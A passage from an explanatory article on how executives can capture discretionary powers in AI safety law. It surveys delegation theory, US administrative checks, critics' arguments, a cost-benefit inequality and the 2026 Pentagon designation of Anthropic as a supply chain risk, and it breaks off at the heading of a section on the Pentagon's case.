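# Discretionary powers in AI safety regulation and their capture by the executive

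## What discretion in safety law is, and how an executive can take it over

Discretion, in law, is the freedom a statute gives an official to choose whether, when and how to act. Governments that want to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily. Their laws mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and usually let a minister, an agency or a commission decide which models are too dangerous and whether the developer must pay a fine, hold back a release or withdraw a model already in use. Executive capture is the use of such powers to serve the aims of a president, minister or ruling party instead of the purpose the law gave them.

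The problem is much older than AI. Much of the scholarship on it concerns drugs, pollution and other long-regulated fields in the United States, where Congress writes the statutes, agencies in the executive branch carry them out, and courts settle what they mean.

### Why legislators delegate

Legislators seldom know enough to make technical judgements themselves. *Delegation to Nonexperts*, a law review article, uses the examples of drinking water and prescription drugs. The public wants both to be safe, but nobody expects lawmakers to spend years studying water chemistry and pharmacology before they vote. Lawmakers also can't foresee everything. Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, lists as one reason for delegating that settling every question in advance is impossible or too burdensome. AI makes both problems worse because models change faster than a legislature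 can amend a statute, so a list of dangers that looked complete when the bill passed may omit the most important one two years later.

Legislators also delegate safety to avoid blame. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, observe that airline safety offers politicians almost nothing else. Voters notice crashes but give little credit for preventing them, so Congress leaves the subject to an agency. On tax, where favours to organised groups pay off at elections, Congress writes the details itself. Only three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority to the executive. Preventing AI disasters looks more like airline safety than like tax. But the airline example depends on legislators and the executive wanting nearly the same thing, fewer accidents at tolerable cost, and with AI they may not. Legislators who delegate then enter what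 scholars sometimes call a policy "lottery", as Stephenson notes, because they cannot be sure how the official in charge will interpret the law.

Legislatures choose how much discretion a law leaves. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industry to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left no discretion. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a libertarian legal group, reviewed the statutes behind major federal rules from two separate years and concluded that Congress can write clear, detailed directions and historically has. This is good evidence that vagueness is avoidable, though it is less helpful for dangers nobody has seen yet.

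Congress can also grant broad discretion but choose carefully who exercises it. In 1988 it wanted to close surplus military bases, but the Democratic majority did not trust the Defense Department to choose them fairly. Congress therefore gave the job to an independent commission, at least half of whose staff had to come from outside the department. The defence secretary, and then Congress, had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. The majority's distrust was reasonable. Two years later, as Epstein and O'Halloran recount, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed his own list, in which over 99 percent of the job losses fell in Democratic districts.

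### Five questions to ask of any safety law

To find the discretion in a safety law, a reader can ask whom the law covers, what counts as a dangerous risk, who makes the finding, what remedy follows, and who can review the decision. The trigger is the finding an official must make before using a power, and the remedy is what the official may then do.

In an invented example, an AI company called Larch is about to release a new model, and its founder has spent the year criticising the president. Congress could have written the safety law in either of these ways.

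| Question | Vague law | Narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any AI system | Models whose training used more than a stated amount of computing power |
| What counts as a dangerous risk? | A "threat to public safety" | In a published test, the model helps untrained people complete a key step in making a listed pathogen |
| Who makes the finding? | The secretary of commerce | Two of three accredited laboratories, in a public report |
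| What remedy follows? | The secretary "may take any appropriate measure" | The secretary must delay release for 60 days, and may extend the delay once after a new test |
| Who can review it? | The law is silent | A federal court, within 14 days, on the laboratories' evidence |

Under the vague law, the secretary could decide that Larch's model threatens public safety because it helps users organise protests, order it off the market indefinitely, and leave a friendlier company's near-identical model alone. The secretary could also ignore a model that actually teaches people to make pathogens, since "may" imposes no duty.

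Under the narrow law, the secretary cannot act until the laboratories report. The rival's model undergoes the same test, and Larch faces a delay of at most 120 days. Some discretion still remains, because somebody has to accredit the laboratories and keep the list of pathogens. A president who wanted to hurt Larch would start by influencing those decisions.

A narrow law can miss serious dangers. A model that is useless to a bioterrorist but able to shut down a power grid falls outside the law, and Congress would have to amend the statute while the danger was live. This is probably the hardest trade-off in the subject. Drafters can ease it by allowing wide discretion on one question and setting strict limits on another. An open-ended trigger, for example, does less harm if the remedy lapses after two weeks. The base-closing law took this approach, allowing wide judgement about which bases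 to close but setting strict rules about who could change the list.

### Capture by industry and capture by the executive

"Regulatory capture" usually means capture by the regulated industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, expects this to happen with AI safety law. It argues that sincere safety advocates supply the moral case, while established developers benefit because compliance costs hurt smaller rivals most.

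In executive capture, the pressure comes from inside the government. Whelan's *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (2022) calls this "internal agency capture" and studies it at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In Britain, *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013), by the think tank Policy Exchange, named "political capture" as a key current threat to independent regulators.

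Whelan argues that presidents may steer an agency's policy but not its scientific findings, and grants that steering policy openly can make agencies more accountable. She rejects the "unitary executive" theory, on which the president may direct the whole executive branch. Supporters of that theory hold roughly that a president cannot capture an agency, because it already belongs to the executive. In the case of Larch, whether the model helps people make pathogens is a scientific finding, and whether the country should tolerate that risk for the sake of growth is a policy question. If a president announces that he accepts the risk, voters can hold him accountable at an election. If he instead presses the testers to report no risk, voters cannot see whom to blame, because his policy decision is presented as a scientific finding.

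The distinction is useful but hard to apply in practice, because a phrase like "unreasonable risk" mixes the two. The statute's purpose is a firmer standard. A new president who changes policy within what the law allows has not captured these powers, even if his critics strongly dislike the result.

An executive that captures a safety agency can turn the agency's powers on a firm that has displeased it, or stop the agency from enforcing the law at all. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules or enforcement made weaker than the legislature intended. A president can weaken them in the same way for his own reasons. Whelan's cases show administrations of both parties interfering with the FDA, in both directions. The Trump administration pressed the FDA to authorise unproven COVID-19 treatments. The Obama administration's health secretary overruled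 the agency and kept an age limit on sales of emergency contraception without a prescription.

Industry capture and executive capture also reinforce each other. An industry can win over the president, who then gives the agency its orders; Whelan calls the president a "conduit" in such cases. A remedy for one kind of capture can also make the other easier. Carpenter and Moss's edited volume treats White House review of regulations as one possible defence against industry capture, but that review also gives the president influence over every major rule.

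Because capture is easy to allege, their standard of proof is useful here. It requires a falsifiable account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from that interest, and evidence that the accused party acted on purpose and plausibly caused the move. Evidence of motive alone is not enough.

### The routes

The simplest way for a president to take over an agency's discretion is through its personnel. A president can appoint loyalists and, unless Congress has provided otherwise, dismiss them for any reason or none. Some agency heads have for-cause protection, which means they can be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect, though the strength of that protection depends on what the courts allow. Dismissals need not be frequent. In Elena Kagan's account, which Whelan quotes, appointees comply out of loyalty, because they want help with budgets and legislation, or because they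 fear removal.

Officials can also change what a statute's words mean without changing the statute. The Justice Department did this in December 2025 to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money. The department's regulations had long covered practices with a discriminatory effect, but a new rule removed that coverage without giving the public a chance to comment (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*). The phrase "threat to public safety" in a safety law would be even easier to broaden or narrow.

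Selective enforcement does not require a new interpretation of the law. Two developers break the same rule, and the agency pursues only one of them. An innocent explanation is nearly always available, because no agency has the staff to pursue every violation.

The executive can also use informal pressure or threats to make a company comply, a practice called jawboning, without issuing an order the company could challenge in court. A developer that sells to the government or needs a licence from it may comply after a phone call that outsiders rarely learn about.

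Finally, a president can invoke an emergency or national security. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency or require Congress to approve a declaration. In 2019 President Trump declared one at the Mexican border to obtain money for a wall after Congress had refused it. AI safety law is vulnerable to such declarations because it exists to prevent imminent catastrophe.

### The ordinary checks in American law

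The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and answer the significant ones before it makes a binding rule. This process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, makes the agency explain its reasons publicly and gives opponents a record to use in court. It applies only to rules, which usually excludes orders against a single company.

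The exceptions matter a good deal for AI. They cover rules that involve military or foreign affairs functions and rules about government contracts. An agency may also skip notice and comment for "good cause", which courts have treated as essentially an emergency power. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which found that the second Trump administration bypassed notice and comment for about 31 percent of its final rules between January and July 2025. Earlier administrations did this too. *Federal Rulemaking*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists 82 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025 for which agencies claimed good cause and published no prior proposal. Courts sometimes reject an agency's claim to an exception. In 2026 a federal judge rejected a foreign affairs claim for new rules on immigration appeals, because the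 government's theory would have covered essentially any immigration rule. The government appealed.

Judicial review is a court's power to examine an official decision and set it aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains the "arbitrary and capricious" test. Judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, gave a rational explanation, and kept to the factors Congress meant it to consider, not whether they would have made the same decision. A founder's criticism of the president is not such a factor. Political influence alone is not enough for a court to set a decision aside, but a false reason can be. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back the first Trump administration's plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the stated justification appeared contrived.

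Courts also decide for themselves what a statute means, and since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. That makes it harder for an agency to reinterpret a statute, though less so where Congress has written "appropriate" or "reasonable", because the court then enforces only the outer limits of the agency's discretion. In rare cases a statute is so broad that a judge has "no law to apply", and the decision can't be reviewed under the Act. A vague trigger therefore widens the official's choice and weakens the court's ability to check it. Judges are also sometimes especially deferential to scientific predictions, and a finding about what a new model might do is a prediction.

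The Act's other gaps match the ways an executive can capture discretion. The Act covers only "final" agency action with legal consequences, and some courts have held that press releases and negotiating positions are not agency action, so much jawboning escapes review. The president is not an "agency" under the Act. Courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce unless the statute gives guidelines for enforcement, and a citizen who merely fears a dangerous model will struggle to show the concrete personal injury that a lawsuit requires. Larch can therefore challenge a vindictive secretary much more easily than the public can challenge one who fails to act.

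The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Larch would have to show that its founder's criticism caused the order, and the government could reply that it would have acted anyway. The amendment also covers informal threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But such claims are hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit over federal pressure on social media platforms because the states and users who sued could not trace their injuries to that pressure.

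Judges often give the executive more room on national security, where they doubt their competence and may not see all the evidence. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the president's remarks about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security rationale. The Court has also held that the law gives judges no standard for reviewing a CIA director's decision to dismiss an employee in "the interests of the United States". But the Congressional Research Service notes that courts read limits on review narrowly when a plaintiff alleges a constitutional violation, so a plaintiff can pursue a free-speech claim even when the court would not hear a claim that the decision was merely unreasonable.

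## The argument that safety regulation invites abuse, and the replies

Some critics conclude from the gaps in the ordinary legal checks that legislatures should not create powers over AI models at all. They argue that a law against AI disasters has to leave officials some discretion, and that people who want to use it for political ends will eventually hold office. By then, so much of a country's work, commerce and conversation may depend on AI that these officials would value control over it far more than control over something like drug approvals. In the critics' view, the law could then do more damage than the accidents it prevents.

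### Vague terms and a hostile leader

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026) that a government can make the usual terms for AI risk mean whatever it likes. The terms he objects to are "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". He was responding to the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of its models. He says that if a model tells users the administration's tariffs are misguided, officials could call it manipulative and forbid its release. They could call it a threat to national security if it refuses to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk if its developer has trained it to refuse unconstitutional orders. Writing such terms into law, he says, hands a power-hungry leader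 "a fully loaded bazooka".

The autonomy example is probably the best of these because it requires little distortion. Safety researchers do worry about models that disobey people, and a rule against disobedience, read literally, would cover a model that refuses an unlawful order.

Patel supports the argument with statutes that have nothing to do with AI safety. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some of them might prove useful later, and a secret court approved the programme for years. The Pentagon threatened to use two laws against Anthropic: a 2018 procurement power meant to keep the Chinese company Huawei's components out of military hardware, and the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. These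 are good examples of officials stretching a statute. The threats against Anthropic also show that a government can pressure an AI company without any AI safety law.

Safety measures take money and time, so each developer has a reason to skip them unless its rivals adopt them too. Patel concedes that regulation could help with this, and he expects some regulation whatever anyone argues. But he says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a government to seize control. He would prefer to ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws limiting what the government itself may do with AI. His model is the Industrial Revolution, which produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Free societies restricted those weapons without putting all of industry under government control.

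A ban on cyberattacks works against a person who launches one but does much less about a developer whose model behaves in ways nobody intended. Enforcement also comes too late if the damage is irreversible. Patel's preference also depends on a forecast that many companies will compete at every level of the industry. He says that if a single company were about to gain an insurmountable lead, he would agree that it should not be a private company.

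### How a narrow regulator could widen

Two years before Patel, Dean Ball argued that a regulator could go wrong even without a would-be despot. Ball is a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration on AI and joined OpenAI in 2026. His 2024 essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, used the California safety bill SB 1047 as a template, but he meant the argument to cover any agency that regulates AI models instead of what people do with them. He expects the political system to distort such a law over time, however well legislators write it.

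He starts by assuming that, over ten to twenty years, AI will threaten the economic interests of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also assumes that regulators feel pressure from those groups and from politicians who depend on them.

Ball then asks the reader to imagine working at a new agency whose only job is to prevent catastrophes. If catastrophes happen, the FBI and other agencies step in, and the new agency has less to do than its founders expected. If none happen, its staff do little but file developers' safety certificates, and they want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, many parents start teaching their children at home with AI. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political actors in California, treat this as an emergency. The tutoring software runs on the frontier models the agency regulates.

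In Ball's scenario, the agency has no authority over education, but legislators ask for its help because it has the experts, and they control its budget. So the staff re-examine the developers' certificates. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and since specialists disagree about best practice, an official who wants to find the assurance inadequate usually can. A strongly worded letter follows, then a subpoena for internal records, then perhaps a lawsuit. At the next session, the grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers. Ball adds that the version of SB 1047 he was reading let the agency change, at will, the computing threshold that brought modified versions of large models under its jurisdiction. The agency might have used that power to reach almost any model that mattered to education or legal services.

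In this story a private interest influences the agency through politicians, much as industry works through presidents in Whelan's account. The story is weak because it relies on a series of guesses, and a narrow law like the one sketched earlier could prevent several of the steps. Ball would presumably reply that the next legislature can widen the law. One reader of the essay offered a real parallel, California's environmental review law, which litigants have used to argue that noise from college students is a type of pollution.

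### From approving models to controlling speech

A few days after Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, predicted on the *All-In* podcast that AI legislation would end in a "surveillance and censorship state". According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan site that quotes him, he expects Congress to create a federal department of AI that would have to approve frontier models. Its regulators would "give their notes", and a developer could not release its model until it had addressed them. Sacks expects the notes to concern disinformation and misinformation, on which officials pressed social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

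The mechanism is plausible because a language model's main product is text, so anyone who reviews the model also reviews what it will tell people. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer changed the model, without ever issuing an order about speech, and users would not know which answers had changed. But this works only if the law's trigger is broad enough to include misinformation. A regulator that may ask only whether a model helps people make pathogens would have little basis for objecting to its answers about vaccines. Sacks's prediction therefore requires either a vague statute, as Patel fears, or a narrow one that later widens, as Ball fears.

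Sacks's historical example is real, but it fits his conclusion poorly. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, called the Biden administration's pressure over content "unacceptable and wrong", according to a congressional committee that Freedom Bunker cites. The administration applied that pressure without any power to license social media platforms, which suggests that a government can attempt censorship without an approval system. However, a company would find it harder to resist an official who could keep its product off the market.

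The worry crosses party lines. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) reports critics' fear that the Trump administration would use licensing to block models it considers "woke" or to extract favours. Sacks's warning is about Democrats. In June 2026 he had publicly made the administration's case after its Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

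American constitutional law might stop this kind of abuse. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *LLMs and SCOTUS* (Bet On It, 2026) that AI output is speech, so the government has no more right to regulate AI companies than to regulate the *New York Times*. If courts agreed, they would strike down Sacks's imagined department, along with most safety laws. But Caplan bets that the Supreme Court will side with the government. A commenter on his post makes what seems a better legal point, that only the output is speech and most AI regulation would target conduct such as safety testing. On that view, a court could uphold mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and still reject an order to change a model's political answers. But a developer would have to be willing to sue and to wait for a ruling while its competitors released their models.

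### The comparison a law has to survive

Patel, Ball and Sacks all describe how abuse could happen under a safety law. Whether that is a reason to reject the law also depends on how much harm the law prevents and how likely abuse would be without it.

Let H be the harm a country expects from AI accidents if it passes no law, and B the amount by which the law reduces that harm. Let A be the cost of political abuse if it occurs, p0 the chance of abuse without the law, and p1 the chance with it. Without the law, the country's expected loss is H + p0A. With the law, it is H − B + p1A. The law is worth having only if it makes the total smaller, which means:

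**B > (p1 − p0)A**

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the terms interact. Abuse causes 1,000 units of harm and has a 10 percent chance of happening without any law.

| Illustrative law | B | p1 | Added cost of abuse, (p1 − p0)A | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety law | 30 | 12% | 20 | 10 |
| Vague safety law | 30 | 15% | 50 | −20 |
| Safety law that also restricts existing powers | 30 | 8% | −20 | 50 |
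| Weak safety law that restricts existing powers | 5 | 8% | −20 | 25 |

With B at 30 and A at 1,000, a law can raise the chance of abuse by up to 3 percentage points before it does more harm than good. A law that lowers the chance of abuse is worth having even if it prevents very few accidents.

A critic of a safety law has to show that officials would abuse it more than they would abuse the powers they already have, not just that they could abuse it. A common mistake is to treat p0 as zero. Someone who did this would attribute the full 12 percent chance of abuse to the narrow law and reject it for an expected harm of 120, even though 100 of those 120 units would be there without the law.

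The formula assumes that abuse would do the same harm with and without the law, and critics have good reason to doubt this. Patel asks whether anyone wants to give the government an apparatus built for the thing it will most want to control. A procurement rule can deprive a developer of customers, whereas a licensing agency could decide what every model in the country is allowed to output. Suppose the chance of abuse stays at 10 percent but the law raises the harm from abuse from 1,000 units to 1,500. The expected harm from abuse then rises by 50 units, so a law that prevents 30 units of accident harm fails the test even though it has not made abuse more likely.

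On Ball's account, p1 starts low and rises as the agency acquires friends, enemies and new duties, so a law might pass the test when enacted and fail it fifteen years later. B could also rise if models become more dangerous. An expiry date would force a later legislature to repeat the comparison, though that legislature would face the same lobbying.

Some people would put A itself much lower. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, defended the Pentagon by asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Someone who extends that principle to AI in general may see political direction of a developer as democratic rather than abusive. Patel rejects the idea that an election obliges anyone to help a leader violate citizens' rights.

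### How much accident harm a law would prevent

Sacks also disputes B. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which he addressed the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had called for slower development. If their unreleased models frighten them, he wrote, they can slow down without anyone's permission. They already face product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and customers punish companies whose models behave unpredictably. On this view, the market and the courts prevent most of what a safety law would prevent, so the law should get credit only for preventing the rest.

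Sacks also objects to the delay that testing would cause. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing a proposed testing body to the DMV, the notoriously slow American office that issues driving licences. He argues that models would wait in a queue while China moved ahead, and he expects the largest developers to end up in control of the process.

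The liability argument has some force, but less for the worst accidents. A company can't pay damages greater than its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it take full account of a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. A developer that slows down alone may also lose its customers to one that doesn't, which is the collective problem Patel concedes. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, made a similar criticism of the voluntary safety pact that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. He told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that the pact was "no substitute for hard law". He also noted that new model generations now arrive within weeks of each other. That pace makes voluntary restraint harder to rely on, but it also makes a slow approval process more burdensome.

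Anthropic has an interest in this part of the dispute. Its safety roadmap, which Patel quotes, suggests that the most advanced systems may eventually need governance closer to that of nuclear energy or finance. Such a regime could burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. It could also give a hostile government new ways to hurt the company, and Patel calls Anthropic naive for missing this risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, does treat the subject as important, however. His June 2026 essay lists the balance of power between state and society as a policy area alongside regulation and public safety.

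Capture can also reduce B, so an estimate has to allow for years in which a president tells the agency not to enforce the law.

### The charge of hypocrisy

When the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, many people who had called for AI regulation objected. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured "government control of AI" now opposed it. He had long feared such control. In an interview excerpt transcribed in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he said officials held meetings in which they planned to let a few large AI companies operate under complete government control. UnHerd quotes him as calling political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media, because he expects AI to run schools, health care and government.

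Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and has argued for government oversight of AI for years, defends himself against the charge of hypocrisy in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026). He says the charge reduces a complicated question to whether someone wants more or less government control. He argues that a person can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers. He adds that someone may believe cities should decide what gets built and yet oppose a mayor who blocks all new housing. That person faces a real tension between the best process and the best result, but is not a hypocrite for noticing it.

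This refutes the charge of inconsistency but doesn't change any term in the inequality, and the fire chief example would fit just as well in Patel's essay. The chief can sell passage through closed streets only because the city gave him the power to close them. A citizen who supported that power isn't a hypocrite, but may have misjudged how the chief would use it or failed to ask for a way to appeal closures. Andreessen's remark is weak as an accusation of bad faith, but harder to dismiss as a warning that supporters of regulation had underestimated p1.

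Wiblin also answers Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter *Stratechery* and argued that Anthropic was naive to resist. Thompson claimed that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's leaders believe, no government will let a private company set terms for its use. Wiblin replies that predicting how the powerful will behave does not make their behaviour acceptable. He adds that a government that truly feared private control of a dangerous technology would make rules for the whole industry and ask Congress for legislation, rather than single out one company in a contract dispute.

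Thompson predicts that states will seize control of powerful AI whatever the law says. If he is right, p0 is already high and refusing to pass a safety law does little to protect developers, though neither man draws this conclusion.

### Orderly rules and improvised ones

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz bases this kind of argument on an event in spring 2026, when the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and Anthropic complied. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (May 2026) treats this as the result of years spent refusing to prepare. Opponents of regulation had said the need would never arise, and when it did, officials improvised under pressure. Mowshowitz thinks improvised controls are worse than planned ones "on every level", and that they prevent companies from planning, favour those with connections, and make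 corruption easier.

Other observers agreed about the problem. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026), noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Its leverage was the prospect of a worse relationship with Anthropic. He warned Trump's supporters that they would like such discretion less under a Democratic president. Ball, who had made the best-known case against a model regulator, objected that "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" had grown up without one. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), he is also alarmed by a nominally voluntary federal testing programme that intelligence agencies run under classified rules. He fears that officials could test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody may disclose.

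The reply is that p0, the chance of political interference without a statute, is well above zero and probably rises as models become more useful to armies and hackers. A commenter on Ball's 2024 essay argued that if a scandal breaks when no regulator exists, politicians will write a law in a panic, and that law will probably be broader than one written calmly.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that any approval system, even an orderly one, slows the spread of useful technology, gives well-connected companies early access, and encourages foreigners to avoid American models. In a later post, *AI #167* (2026), he calls a system like the FDA's the worst option unless the aim is to halt AI development. He could support a regime that covered only the biggest models from the leading developers and used formal procedures that are hard to abuse.

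His evidence that governments improvise is stronger than his evidence that a statute would have stopped them. A government with a formal licensing power can still make private threats, and they may be more effective because it can refuse a licence. A statute would also make the government's demands harder to ignore. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request about Mythos because no law required it to comply, whereas a company that ignored an order under a licensing law would face penalties.

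### Whether a statute can narrow existing powers

Some people who dislike pre-release approval still want Congress to legislate, because they think the executive already has too much discretion. Mowshowitz quotes a member of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, who called the reported White House plan "ripe for abuse no matter the administration" and asked Congress for a national framework. In terms of the inequality, they are claiming that a good law could make p1 smaller than p0.

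A safety law can reduce the chance of abuse only if it takes some power away from officials. Suppose no safety law exists, and a president wants to hurt Larch, the invented company whose founder criticises him. Patel lists some of the tools already available. The government can hold up permits for the power plants that data centres need, or bring antitrust cases. It can also let Larch's chip suppliers and investors know, without putting it in writing, that their federal contracts depend on dropping Larch. If Congress passed the narrow law described earlier, with its accredited laboratories and 60-day delays, the president would keep all these tools and gain some influence over the laboratories, so the chance of abuse would go up a little.

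The risk of abuse could fall if Congress made this procedure the only way for officials to delay a model on safety grounds, and gave developers a quick appeal whenever an official tried another route. A president who wanted to stop Larch's release could then no longer use safety as an excuse once the laboratories had cleared the model. Freedom Bunker reported that senators were negotiating a bill in autumn 2026 that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. That would leave developers better off than they are under jawboning. But some companies may be too frightened to appeal, and officials could still put pressure on them through antitrust or power permits, which an exclusive procedure for safety decisions would not cover.

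Patel wants laws that limit the government's own use of AI, which would also reduce the danger of abuse. They would create no new authority over developers, and they would weaken the incentive to abuse existing powers, because a president who may not run a surveillance programme gains less by forcing a company to serve one. They would do almost nothing to prevent accidents, so a legislature that takes both dangers seriously would need both these laws and a safety law. They would also work only if officials obeyed them, and the phone records programme ran for years on a secret interpretation of a public statute.

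## The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

The dispute that prompted Patel's essay began in early 2026, when the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic disagreed over two contract clauses limiting the military's use of the company's Claude models. By early March the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from government contracts on security grounds. Nobody has publicly reported an earlier designation of an American company.

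### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used its models.

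In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

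The Pentagon replied that military policy and legislation already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, the radio station WFMD reported. If he was right, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would decide what the military could do.

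Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the models being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered all agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

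The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received notices under two statutes on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What the two statutes were written for

Congress created the first power, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. The second power, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its legislative history concerns foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei, according to Endrias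 and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*. They found one publicly reported use of either statute, a September 2025 order that kept Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, out of intelligence contracts.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" technology that an agency buys |
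| Alternatives | The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None | 30 days and a chance to respond, unless national security is urgent |
| Remedy | Exclusion from Pentagon work on national security systems | Exclusion from the agency's technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Review | The statute bars it if the government limits disclosure of its decision, though constitutional claims may survive | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

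Because § 3252 gives the supplier no hearing, the law's safeguards depend on officials and Congress. The secretary must consult procurement staff, make written findings, and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Hegseth wrote that no milder measure was available, but he discussed none in his decision or in his six identical letters to the committees. The obvious alternative was to buy from another vendor, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many others. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence under secretary. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office the job.

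Hegseth's order to contractors went much further than either statute allowed. Amazon and Google are large military contractors and also supply the computing that Anthropic runs on, so if they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic could not have operated. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that when the government wanted comparable restrictions on Huawei, Congress passed a law. The government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

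### The case for the Pentagon

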